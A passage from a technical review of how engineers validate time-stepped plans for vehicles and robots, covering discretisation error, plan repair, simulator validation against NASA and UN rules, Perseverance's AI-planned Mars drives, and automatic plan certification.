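Cardellini and colleagues put the actions into groups and give each group its own clock. An action can change its group's time step, so both rovers switch to a 30 s step while they recharge. Their program writes these clocks into the PDDL+ problem, so existing planners can use them without modification.

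Further tests on established problems used a simpler version with one decision step and kept the simulation step at 0.1 s. Lengthening the decision step from 0.1 s to 1 s raised the share of landing problems that UPMurphi solved within 300 s from 5% to 100%, and the share of linear car problems from 0% to 54%. With its default search, ENHSP took 1.8 s on the landing problems using its built-in version of the two steps and 5.7 s using the translated version.

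Longer decision steps exclude any plan that needs an action between two decision points. A plan for this restricted problem also solves the original one, but the restricted problem may have no solution even when the original does. A corollary in the paper states this the wrong way round. So if the planner finds no plan, the decision step is the first thing to shorten.

### Turning validation into a planning problem

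Few validators can handle all of PDDL+. Percassi, Scala and Vallati (2022), in *The Power of Reformulation*, address this by turning validation into a new planning problem. It contains only the actions of the finished plan, each available only at its planned time and in its planned order. A planner can solve this problem only if the plan is valid, so any suitable planner can serve as a validator, with either continuous or discrete time.

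A planner that checks its own plan using the same time step will repeat its own errors. A planner that handles continuous time is a better choice for the check.

### Replaying a symbolic plan at another step

*PPS* (Scala, Percassi and Vallati, 2026) presents a simulator that replays a PDDL+ plan with any time step the user chooses (1.0 by default). PPS can print the complete state at every step. For an invalid plan, it reports the first action whose preconditions fail and when they fail. It also lists the unmet goals and estimates how far the final state is from them.

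PPS simulates only at multiples of the chosen time step, so every action time in the plan has to be a multiple of the new step. UPMurphi places every action at a clock tick, so if it planned with a 1 s step, steps of 0.5 s or 0.1 s will work but 0.4 s will not. The plan also needs an end marker, and PPS ignores any action listed after it.

PPS never solves the continuous equations, so a pass at a finer step is evidence that the plan is valid, but not proof. Suppose a car accelerates from rest at 5 m/s² for 4 s and must not travel more than 39.95 m. It actually travels 40 m, but the usual discrete rule, which updates the position before the velocity, gives 30 m with a step of 1 s, 39 m with 0.1 s and 39.9 m with 0.01 s. The plan passes all three replays even though it breaks the limit. The trend in these distances is more informative than the passes, because extrapolating from any two of the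 distances to a step of zero gives 40 m.

PPS shares a software library with ENHSP, so a bug in that library could affect both the plan and the replay. VAL or a separately written simulation is a more independent check of an ENHSP plan.

### Repairing a plan instead of replacing it

Sometimes a plan fails because a single action is badly timed. In one of Howey and colleagues' examples, the operator of a tank opens a valve, increases the flow and later reduces it. The tank must end up nearly empty without running dry. If the operator reduces the flow at 86 time units, the tank runs dry. Reducing it a little earlier fixes the plan without a new search.

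VAL helps with such repairs by reporting which condition failed and what would have to be true for the action to work. If the condition must hold over an interval, VAL reports the times when it does hold. This basic form of advice does not specify which action to add or move, because that choice may cause new conflicts elsewhere in the plan.

*On the Notion of Fixability of PDDL+ Plans* (2023), by Percassi, Scala and Vallati, treats repair as planning with restrictions. The planner must keep all the original actions and add none, but it can change their timing. The user can also fix their order or limit each action to a time window. The paper proves that checking a plan takes polynomial time, while rescheduling one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

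To test this, Percassi and colleagues took valid plans and randomly shifted the times of their actions. Repairing the plans required less search than planning from scratch when the order of actions was fixed and the time windows were narrow, but the results were mixed when the actions could move freely. According to *Fixing Plans for PDDL+ Problems* (2023), repair also allowed planners to solve more problems with short time steps. This suggests that it would be useful to find a plan with a coarse step and then adjust its timing with a fine one.

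Changing when actions happen cannot fix a plan that needs different actions. The braking car already brakes from the start, so changing the timing cannot stop it within 35 m. A plan may also include a motion that the vehicle cannot perform. *From Kinematics to Dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that learns to refine a hybrid planner's plan into one that is physically feasible.

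### What to do after a failure

Before changing the planner, it is worth repeating the replay with a tighter tolerance and checking how it supplies the inputs, because a faulty replay can reject a sound plan. If the failure remains, the next test is to keep the inputs fixed and run the planner's own model with half the step, then a quarter. The pattern of the results usually points to the right response:

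| What the checks show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The plan fails even in the planner's own model with the original step | Wrong units, start state or action times in the exported plan | Correct the export and repeat the check |
| The prediction moves towards the replay, by less each time | The time step is too long | Shorten the step and plan again |
| The planner finds no plan at all | Decisions are too far apart, or the rounding is too coarse | Shorten the decision step or refine the rounding |
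| The prediction jumps about or moves further away as the step shrinks | An unsuitable integrator, or an event between ticks | Change the integrator, or put a time point at the event |
| One condition fails briefly and the rest of the plan holds | An action is slightly too early or too late | Repair the timing |
| The plan passes with nominal values but fails with weak brakes or a long delay | The safety margin is too small | Widen the margin and plan again |
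| The planner's model and its replay agree at short steps, but a detailed simulation or the vehicle does not | Model error | Correct the model |

For the braking car with an obstacle at 35 m, each halving of the time step halves the change in the speed-first prediction, so the time step is causing the change. The extrapolated stopping distance is 40 m, which is beyond the obstacle, so this plan will fail however short the step is. The planner needs both a shorter step and a different plan, such as one with a lower approach speed.

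A wider margin can also replace a shorter step. For this car, the speed-first rule with a 1 s step is wrong by 10 m, so 10 m of extra margin would make the coarse planner safe in this respect. This is reasonable on an open road, where there is plenty of room and a finer search might take hours. It is a poor choice in a narrow street. It is also risky when nobody knows the cause of the failure, because the error may be larger in the next plan.

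Some model errors come from the planning language itself. PDDL+ has no square root, so Della Penna and colleagues also tested a version of a chemical plant model that uses a quadratic polynomial instead. When the tank is empty, the polynomial gives 1.006 instead of 1. Shortening the time step cannot remove this 0.6% error, and a validator that uses the same polynomial will not detect it.

### When to stop

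The loop can end with an accepted plan once the plan passes an independent check and its margin to every limit exceeds the errors the check leaves out. Further refinement is then unnecessary, even if the predicted path still changes slightly. In the braking budget, for example, halving the 0.05 s step again would have saved only 0.25 m.

It should end without a plan, or with a change to the task, in three situations:

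- The extrapolated result breaks a limit by more than its own estimated error, and the planner finds no alternative.
- Two successive refinements leave the same failure almost unchanged, so its cause lies elsewhere.
- The next refinement would cost more than the available time or memory. If the generator's trend continued, a step of 0.5 s would produce about 600 million states and take roughly five hours.

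A search that ends without a plan does not prove that the task is impossible. Percassi and colleagues point out that whether an unrestricted PDDL+ problem has a plan is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. The engineer can conclude only that no validated plan is available, so the vehicle should not start the manoeuvre.

When the check uses random disturbances, repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe plan will pass by chance. A plan with a 1% chance of collision per run has a 37% chance of completing 100 Monte Carlo runs without a collision. If the planner produces three such plans, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. The plan that finally passes should therefore be tested again on a new, larger set of runs that were not used to choose it.

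## Whether the simulator matches the vehicle

A plan can pass every replay and still fail on the road if the simulator models the car incorrectly. Suppose an obstacle is 42 m away. The planner uses a very short time step and a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², and predicts that the car will stop after 40 m. The replay uses the same deceleration, so its result matches to the millimetre. But the real brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², so the car needs 44.4 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h).

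### Errors that the planner and the simulator share

Engineers copy the planner's parameters into the replay, which isolates the discretisation error but also carries over every wrong parameter. The planner and the replay are therefore likely to share errors. They also share any errors in a map or vehicle software library that both use.

Both programs can also lack the same equation. If both treat the road as flat, neither accounts for a 5% downhill slope, which reduces the car's deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². A car with good brakes then needs 44.3 m to stop, almost the same distance as a car with weak brakes on a flat road, so a single braking test cannot distinguish the slope from weak brakes. If the engineers tested the car on that slope and blamed the brakes, they would lower the braking in the model to 4.5 m/s², and the simulator would match the test. On a 10% slope the car would need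 49.7 m, but the simulator would still predict 44.4 m.

Monte Carlo runs with varied brake strength would probably have revealed the weak brakes. The runs would still have missed the slope, because engineers can vary only the quantities in the model, and the slope was not one of them.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, while validation checks whether they are the right equations for the vehicle. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". The intended use matters because a simulator that ignores tyre grip may be good enough for planning a parking manoeuvre but useless for an emergency stop.

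NASA divides each check again:

| Check | Question | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Does the program contain what its design specifies? | The program updates position with the intended formula |
| Solution verification | Is the numerical error of this run small enough? | Halving the time step barely changes the stopping distance |
| Conceptual validation | Does the design include the effects that matter? | The model includes slopes and brake delay |
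| Empirical validation | Do the results match measurements? | The simulated and measured stopping distances agree |

A replay with a more accurate integrator belongs in the second row.

Verification should come first, because a numerical error can cancel a modelling error. Suppose the braking car's measured stopping distance is 40 m, but the speed-first simulator, with its 1 s step, predicts 30 m. An engineer lowers the braking in the model to 4 m/s² instead of looking for the numerical error. The simulated car now travels 16 + 12 + 8 + 4 + 0 = 40 m, which matches the measurement. From 12 m/s, however, the simulator predicts 8 + 4 + 0 = 12 m, but the real car needs 14.4 m.

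Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements. This is legitimate, but the drives used for calibration cannot also validate the simulator, because the engineer chose the parameters to fit them. Huang and colleagues used separate flights for calibration and validation in their quadrotor test.

### Comparing a simulator with recorded drives

A typical comparison for a car or a drone goes as follows:

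1. Choose manoeuvres that cover the speeds, accelerations and surfaces that future plans will use.
2. Drive each one several times, to find out how much the vehicle's own behaviour varies.
3. Record the commands that reached the motors and brakes, together with the measured states, on one clock.
4. Start the simulator from the measured starting state and give it the recorded commands.
5. Compare the simulated and measured states at the same times.
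6. Calibrate with some of the drives and test with the others.

The commands in step 3 have to be the ones that the vehicle applied. If a feedback controller corrected the plan during the run, replaying the planned commands would mix the controller's corrections with the model error. Timing offsets also distort the comparison. At 20 m/s, an offset of 0.05 s looks like a position error of 1 m.

For an unstable vehicle, engineers can compare the simulated and recorded paths over short stretches or include the controller in the simulation, as they would for a replay. If they include the controller, they also need to compare its simulated and recorded corrections.

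No single error measure is enough:

| Measure | Calculation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| End-point error | Difference at the last moment | Misses deviations on the way |
| Root-mean-square error | Square root of the average squared difference | Dilutes a brief, large error |
| Largest error | Greatest difference at any sampled moment | One faulty sensor reading can determine it |
| Clearance error | Simulated minus measured smallest distance to a limit | Applies only to the obstacles in that test |

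Root-mean-square error can hide a rare large error. If a simulator is wrong by 1 m in one of 100 samples and exact in the rest, its root-mean-square error is only 0.1 m. The largest error and the clearance error are more useful for safety limits. The sign of the clearance error also matters, because overestimating the clearance by 1 m is dangerous, while underestimating it only leads to some good plans being rejected.

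Measurements vary, so NASA compares both their average and their spread with the simulation's. For a favourable comparison, the uncertainty intervals of the simulation and the measurements must at least overlap. Suppose ten measured stops from 20 m/s average 41.2 ± 1 m, and the simulator predicts 40 ± 0.5 m. The intervals run from 40.2 to 42.2 m and from 39.5 to 40.5 m, so the simulator meets the minimum. It still predicts stops that are 1.2 m too short on average, and the safety margin has to cover that difference.

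Overlap alone is a weak test because careless measurements make it easier to pass. If the measured distances were uncertain by 5 m, a simulator that predicted 36.5 m would also pass. NASA leaves the stricter criteria to each project, which must record them. It makes sense to set the largest acceptable error before the drives, based on the margin the plans will use.

### Why mild manoeuvres say little about the limit

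On a flat road, a tyre can exert a force of at most roughly the friction coefficient μ times the load on the tyre. A car therefore cannot brake or corner harder than about μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². Below that limit, μ may hardly affect the motion.

Suppose a simulator is set up for dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.9, but the test road is wet and has a coefficient of 0.6. If the car brakes gently at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s, the simulated car and the real one both stop in 66.7 m. A hundred such tests would agree perfectly without revealing the wrong coefficient. In an emergency stop at 8 m/s² from the same speed, the simulated car stops in 25 m, but the real car can brake at only 5.9 m/s² and needs 34 m.

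The same happens in bends. At small slip angles, a tyre's sideways force grows almost in proportion to the angle, so a linear tyre model fits the measurements well. Near the limit of grip, the real force levels off, while the force predicted by the linear model keeps rising with the angle.

NASA defines a simulator's domain of validation as the region of inputs where its outputs compare favourably with measurements. Each output can have its own domain, so a simulator may predict speed well in conditions where it predicts sideways position poorly. If a plan takes the vehicle outside the domain, the simulator's predictions are extrapolations.

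The domain has to cover combinations of conditions. Suppose engineers tested braking at up to 5 m/s² on a straight road and cornering at up to 5 m/s² at constant speed, both with μ = 0.6. A plan that brakes and corners that hard at once stays within each tested range, but it needs √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 m/s², which is more than the road allows.

### DynLimit: demand, response and outcome

*DynLimit* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation benchmark for driving near the handling limit. The benchmark separately records the demand that a manoeuvre prescribes, the simulated car's response, and whether the car completed the task, all of which a pass rate mixes together.

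The demand is the largest acceleration in the prescribed manoeuvre, as a fraction of what friction allows:

D = max √(aₓ² + a_y²) / (μg)

Here aₓ is the acceleration along the road and a_y the acceleration across it, both at the same moment. For the plan that brakes and corners at 5 m/s² with μ = 0.6, D is 1.2. The task may still be possible when D is above 1, because the car may be able to avoid the obstacle by a different path or at a different speed.

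The benchmark has eight families of tasks, including curves, emergency stops, slaloms and roads with less grip on one side. Xiao and colleagues ran each family in three friction environments, at five levels of difficulty and with three controllers. Pure Pursuit steers towards a point 12 m ahead on the reference path, Stanley steers to reduce the sideways error, and the lattice planner first chooses a local path and then follows it with Pure Pursuit. Of these 360 runs, 148 passed. The totals for the controllers were close, at 53, 46 and 49 passes out of 120, but they passed different tasks. In the family that combines braking and steering around an obstacle, the passes out of five were:

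| Controller | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.6 | μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Stanley | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lattice planner | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Demand levels ranged from 0.5 to 1.3. The lattice planner left the road even at the lowest level when the friction coefficient μ was 0.3, but passed even at the highest level when μ was 0.6. The demand formula already accounts for friction, so demand alone does not predict the outcome.

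The car's response does not predict whether it fails a test either. In one curve, the car steered by the Stanley controller slid at up to 15.4° to its direction of travel, yet it finished and stayed at least 1.57 m from the edge of the road. The car steered by Pure Pursuit slid at no more than 10.5° but failed because it crossed the edge by 0.09 mm. In an obstacle test, the two cars' sideways positions were within about a centimetre of each other just before the Stanley car hit the obstacle. The Stanley car was angled 24° from the road and the other car only 11°, so one of the Stanley car's corners reached further. The Stanley car's tyres had used at most 92% of the available grip before the collision.

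Engineers who validate a simulator can use the same separation. If they compare only passes and failures, they may count a 0.09 mm difference as complete disagreement and two very different motions as agreement. They should first confirm that the vehicle and the simulator received the same manoeuvre, then compare the motions, and then the outcomes.

The results also show that it is risky to infer what happens between tested conditions. When Xiao and colleagues increased the difference in grip between the left and right wheels, Pure Pursuit passed the first two levels on the most slippery surface, failed the third and passed the last two. Further runs placed one boundary between a demand of 0.85, where Pure Pursuit took the curve, and 0.90, where it left the road. Moving the starting position sideways by up to 0.2 m in another 72 runs changed none of the outcomes. Those runs covered only four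 fixed offsets at three levels of demand, so they are weak evidence that the results are robust.

DynLimit cannot show how a real car would behave. Every run used the same simplified, uncalibrated car model, which Xiao and colleagues did not compare with a vehicle or another simulator. They did check that the program reached the same verdicts during the runs and afterwards from the records, but both verdicts came from the same code, so a mistake in a task rule would appear in both. They cite earlier work with real driving data in which the effect of simplifying the car model depended on how close the car was to its acceleration limit. This supports validating a simulator separately for hard manoeuvres.

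### NASA's standard for simulations

NASA wrote the first version of its standard after the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version has 43 requirements, and several of them bear directly on a plan's replay:

- The project must verify and validate the simulation, and record the domain in which each check holds.
- It must use the simulation within those domains and for permitted purposes. Otherwise it has to attach a warning that names the limit exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences.
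- A report to decision makers must estimate the uncertainty of the results in numbers or in words, or state clearly that no estimate exists.
- The report must also list known defects, unmet acceptance criteria and any error messages from the run.

The standard grades the evidence for validation from 0 to 4:

| Level | Source of the measurements | Conditions covered | Outputs that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
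| 4 | The real vehicle in its operating environment | The whole operating range | All |
| 3 | The real vehicle in a representative environment | A significant part of the range | All important ones |
| 2 | A representative vehicle | Points within the range | Some important ones |
| 1 | None; the design is sound on paper | – | – |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | – | – |

A more detailed simulation can replace measurements at levels 2 to 4 only if it meets the conditions for the same level. Without this rule, two unvalidated simulators could be used to validate each other.

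NASA does not require any particular level. A project sets its own thresholds and reports any shortfall, so a simulator with level 1 evidence can comply with the standard if the project reports this honestly. That is reasonable for a standard that covers everything from rocket engines to ground operations, but compliance does not prove accuracy. Readers also need to know which level the simulator reached, and for which manoeuvres. The accompanying handbook, which NASA (2025) revised, adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

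### European and UN rules for automated driving

In the EU, a fully automated vehicle needs type-approval, an official certificate that its design meets the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to document why its driving system is free of unreasonable risk and to describe the methods and software behind that conclusion. The regulation provides for criteria to judge the manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains", the sets of connected programs that make up a simulation. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has written technical guidance on assessing the credibility of such toolchains.

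The latest amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mainly concerns automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these systems. In the existing technical annexes, the amendment changes only one figure and the rules on managing suppliers.

Countries adopted new UN rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the negotiations. The rules consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, the second of which is not yet in force. Under a notice from the UN (2026), dated 30 July, the treaty's members have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

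Manufacturers have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reports. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a summary of the draft by a company that sells simulation software, lists the main documents:

- the scope, limitations and assumptions of each toolchain
- its sources of uncertainty
- estimates of its numerical error
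- an explanation of any discrepancy between simulated and real results

A late amendment, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), added the duty to document each toolchain's scope and limitations. It was part of the text that went to the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

The UN rules thus call for both verification, through numerical error estimates, and validation, through comparisons with real results. They do not set a single accuracy figure for credibility. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, explains that they rely on assurance of safety instead of explicit performance figures. The negotiators said much the same in March, according to the meeting report published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The manufacturer will therefore have to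 justify how much simulation error is acceptable, and the assessor will have to judge that justification.

The guidance document is meant to make those judgements more consistent, and its draft covers how to assess a simulation's credibility. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an October paper on the next phase still lists testing provisions that need work. It is hard to say how much evidence assessors will demand until they have applied the rules to real cases.

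### Perseverance's drives of December 2025

NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars that an AI model had planned, covering 210 m on 8 December 2025 and 246 m on 10 December. The drives show how a team combined simulation with other safeguards, and how little of such a check may become public. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, describes them in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

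A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a rover on Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop the rover in time when something goes wrong. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never moved again, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Human planners normally study images of the terrain and set waypoints, which are fixed places where the rover starts following new instructions.

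Anthropic's model Claude set most of the waypoints for these drives. It used high-resolution images from an orbiting camera called HiRISE, slopes from digital elevation models, and information the engineers gave it from years of driving the rover. According to Anthropic, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

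JPL then ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables. JPL writes that this check ensured the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic writes that it also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

Both descriptions can be true, but they support different conclusions. A compatibility check shows that the rover can carry out the commands, but only a check of positions and hazards resembles replaying a plan against its safety limits. JPL runs the simulation, so it is safer to rely on its narrower description. The number of variables does not show that the simulation is accurate, because it can track half a million quantities and still model the slope or sand incorrectly.

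The engineers' own review led the drivers to divide the route more finely in a narrow corridor, where ground-level images that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides. Anthropic describes the changes as minor, but this one came from independent measurements of the terrain. Neither account identifies the terrain data used in the simulation. If the simulation used only the orbital data that Claude had, it could not have shown the ripples any more clearly.

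The rover also chose its own course between waypoints, using a navigation system called AutoNav that photographs the ground as the rover moves and builds a 3D map of hazards. AutoNav has evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of the distance Perseverance has driven, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths AutoNav considered from moment to moment on 10 December.

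AutoNav could choose routes only inside "keep-in zones," according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. Such zones make validation easier because engineers do not need to predict the exact path if they establish that the whole zone is safe. Human drivers also planned the opening stretch of the second drive themselves, using the rover's images of the ground ahead.

NASA's map of that drive shows the rover's actual route in orange and the planned route, where its wheels would have gone if it had followed the waypoints, in magenta. The map compares the plan with the result, but it does not test the simulator, because the magenta lines are not the simulation's prediction of the drive. It also does not give the distance between the two routes. AutoNav was free to choose its own course, so a gap between them could be a sensible detour, an error in following the route, or both.

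Both drives succeeded, which is good evidence that the combination of AI planner, simulation, human review, zones and AutoNav worked on those two days, but much weaker evidence about any one part. Even if we treat the drives as independent trials of this combination, two successes rule out only failure rates above about 78% at 95% confidence.

The public accounts give no error bound for the rover's predicted positions, no required clearance from hazards and no threshold at which the simulation would have rejected the route. They also do not explain how JPL validated the digital twin on sand and slopes like these. JPL may well have this information, but it cannot be inferred from NASA's standard, which applies to JPL only as far as JPL's contracts specify. Testing the simulator from outside would require its predicted positions for the path that AutoNav actually chose and the positions that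 the rover measured.

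## Making validation an automatic step

Engineers usually set up these checks by hand. They export the plan, choose an integrator and judge from a plot whether the replay agrees with the plan. Some planning software already automates part of this process. Haman and Rao's optimiser simulates every interval while it refines the mesh, and the discretise-and-validate loop sends each plan to VAL. But checking every plan without an engineer requires a validator that the planning software can call as a function, with fixed inputs and outputs and a time limit.

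### Inputs, outputs and time allowance

The validator needs four inputs, shown here for the braking car with an obstacle at 49 m:

| Input | Contents | Braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Control inputs with their times, the rule for the input between time points, and the starting state | Brake at a constant 5 m/s² from 20 m/s until the car stops |
| Model | Equations, parameters, and the conditions in which measurements support them | s′ = v, v′ = −5, on a flat, dry road |
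| Limits | Every condition g(x) ≤ 0, with its units | s − 49 ≤ 0, in metres |
| Error budget | A distance for each error that the replay leaves out | Weak brakes 4.4 m, delay 4.0 m, localisation 0.3 m |

Let c be the smallest clearance in the replay, e a bound on the error in c, and m the total of the error budget. The bound e has to cover the replay's numerical error and any movement between its checks. The validator then returns one of three results:

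- accept, if c − e ≥ m
- reject, if c + e < m
- undecided, in all other cases.

In the simulation, the car stops after 40 m, which leaves a clearance c of 9 m. The required clearance m is 8.7 metres. If the error bound e is 0.1 m, the true clearance is at least 8.9 m, so the validator accepts the plan. If e is 0.5 m, the true clearance could be anywhere from 8.5 to 9.5 m, so the result is undecided. If the obstacle is at 48 m and e is 0.1 m, the true clearance is at most 8.1 m, so the validator rejects the plan.

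An undecided result often needs only a more accurate replay, which the program can arrange itself:

```
repeat up to 5 times:
    replay the plan; compute c and e
    if c - e >= m: return accept
    if c + e < m:  return reject, limit, time, c
    tighten the tolerance and shorten the checking interval
return undecided
```

A rejection should include the time and cause of the failure, because "Plan invalid" alone does not show what the planner should change. For the obstacle at 35 m, a useful message would report that the car reaches the obstacle after 2.59 s, still moving at 7 m/s, and that the planner's predicted stopping distance rises from 30 m towards 40 m as its time step shrinks.

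The vehicle must not execute a plan that the validator has not decided on, so it needs a fallback. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), which has a language model rewrite the controller of a simulated robot arm, returns to the previous working controller if the new code does not compile or start. If the code fails during a step, the arm receives a zero command, which stops it. A car moving at 20 m/s keeps that speed if it receives a zero acceleration command, so its fallback has to be a complete stopping manoeuvre that the validator has already accepted.

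A check run before deployment can take minutes or hours, but on board, planning and checking together have to fit into the replanning interval, which was 0.5 s for one of Kousik and colleagues' robots. The setup can take longer than the check itself. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier overtaking system in which the model check took about 20 ms, but compiling the model and exchanging data with the driving simulator raised the delay to about 3 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 60 m.

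Chandler and colleagues removed this delay by building a small model checker into the robot's own code. The checker plans several moves around nearby obstacles on a low-powered computer, which matters because even Perseverance navigates with a 133 MHz processor. They assume that the obstacles stand still, the robot's motion errors stay within a tolerance, and the sensor noise is bounded.

### Platform-aware mission planning

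A mission planner chooses high-level actions and usually has only a rough model of the machine that will carry them out. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) adds a timed automaton of that machine, called the platform. A timed automaton is a set of states with clocks that determine when the machine can move from one state to another. The platform may behave in several ways between two commands. A plan is a solution only if, for every possible behaviour, it is safe and each command is possible at its planned time.

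In their example, a factory must complete two work actions of 20 time units each. After the first, a component is hot and needs either 10 units of rest or a cooling action of 2 units, but the planner's model does not include this heat. The process should finish within 50 units, because after that the platform may enter a bad state. A plan that waits 11 units between the work actions misses the deadline, and a plan that waits 1 unit sends a command that the machine cannot carry out while the component is hot. Adding the cooling action solves both problems.

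The planner and the checker find such a plan in a loop:

1. The planner proposes an order of starts and ends, with a range of possible times for each.
2. A solver searches those ranges for a timetable that works for every behaviour of the platform.
3. If no timetable works, the solver finds the shortest opening sequence that already fails at all possible times.
4. The planner rules out every plan that begins with that sequence and proposes another.

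Rejecting one timetable at a time would achieve little, because the planner could move an action by a fraction of a second and propose almost the same plan again. With a four-hour limit per problem, the loop solved 130 benchmark problems, while a method that combined planning and checking in one large formula solved 87. The loop needed one to eight rounds.

The guarantee depends on a user-supplied bound on how many steps the platform can take for each event in the plan. If this bound is too low, the solver may miss a longer execution that is unsafe. Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues demonstrate this in *Generalizing Platform-Aware Mission Planning for Infinite-State Timed Transition Systems*. When they set the bound to 2, the earlier loop returned some invalid plans. They replace the solver with a model checker that needs no such bound. On benchmarks that both versions can express, the new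 method solved 94 problems, while the earlier loop solved only three with correct bounds, which had to be found by hand.

The new version can also compare the planner's state with the platform's. In one example, a truck moves more slowly when it is loaded. In the planner's model, the truck reaches its destination, 200 distance units away, after 200 time units. In the platform's model, a truck with one package has covered only 100 distance units by then, so the checker rejects the plan. The accepted plan allows 400 time units for each loaded drive. The checker makes the same comparison that an engineer makes in a replay, but for every possible execution.

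However, both versions model time with clocks, not equations of motion. The truck's position changes only when a drive ends, so the check would miss an obstacle halfway along the road. The method therefore suits schedules, but the trajectory within each action still needs its own replay. The original paper leaves platforms with continuous motion to future work.

### Certifying plans from learned planners

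Neural networks can now plan trajectories directly. A diffusion planner, for example, starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a path remains. Such networks often contain millions of parameters, but tools that prove properties of neural networks can handle controllers of only a few hundred neurons. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) therefore takes one finished plan and, instead of the planner, verifies a small neural controller that makes the vehicle follow that plan. This controller typically has two layers of eight neurons.

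The program computes a set containing every state the vehicle can reach at each time step, for a range of starting states and disturbances. If every set is clear of obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, the plan goes into a library. During operation, the learned planner still proposes a plan, but the vehicle follows the most similar plan in the library.

The library does not have to be huge. If each new plan has a 5% chance of being close enough to the one the planner later proposes, their theorem gives a 95% chance that 60 draws will include a suitable match. The theorem assumes that there are no random disturbances and that the plans close to the proposed one can also be certified.

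For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion planner were safe when the drone executed them open loop, and 94.4% were safe with the tracking controller. For a planner based on flow matching, a related technique, 68.5% of 108 plans were safe open loop and 81.5% were safe with the controller. In a test with a wheeled robot, the controller followed plans that a vision-language model had drawn from an image, and 16% of 50 trials were safe. The certified plans were safe from every starting state in the tested range, but the method discards any plan it cannot certify, so this result does not measure how often the planners succeed.

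Proof can be worth the extra computation because it can catch rare failures that random simulation misses. In one test, a million random simulations of a drone passing an obstacle found only seven collisions, but the enclosure overlapped the obstacle, which revealed the danger at once. At that collision rate, a batch of 3,000 Monte Carlo runs would find no collisions about 98% of the time.

Computing the enclosures took 52 to 123 s for the simpler vehicles and 2,153 s, or about 36 minutes, for a five-second flight of a drone with twelve state variables. Checking stored enclosures against a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 s. It therefore looks practical to compute the enclosures before deployment and have the vehicle's onboard computer check them against the obstacles.

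One serious gap for automatic validation is that the certificate applies to a model that moves in time steps. For the wheeled robot, this model uses the explicit Euler method with a step of 0.1 s. A robot that drives half a circle at 1 m/s ends up about 10 cm from the position the model predicts. The robot can also move up to 5 cm closer to an obstacle between checks. Nath and colleagues include neither distance, so an automatic validator would have to add both to the error budget or compute the enclosures in continuous time. A physical wheeled robot stayed inside its enclosures in two demonstrations, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about rare errors.

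### Monitoring Autoware's controller

A proof about a model applies to a vehicle's software only if the software behaves as the model assumes. Ishii (2026) tests this condition in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*. The study covers the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that turns a planned trajectory into steering and acceleration commands.

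In the abstract model, a car drives along an arc towards a waypoint. Ishii used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that if the commands meet certain conditions, the car stays within a distance ε of the arc, and its speed is within a tolerance of the target whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The conditions limit the curvature and acceleration and require enough remaining distance to reach the target speed. The proof covers the continuous motion between control steps, which Nath and colleagues' certificate does not.

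A monitoring program then examined recordings of Autoware in two simulators, a simple one and the more detailed AWSIM. It divided 163 planned routes through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo into overlapping stretches, each ending at a waypoint. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

| Result | Simple simulator (%) | AWSIM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met, so no verdict | 9.4 | 11.2 |
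| Conditions held, car reached the waypoint | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Conditions held, car missed the waypoint | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Conditions broken, car reached the waypoint | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Conditions broken, car missed the waypoint | 5.7 | 10.3 |

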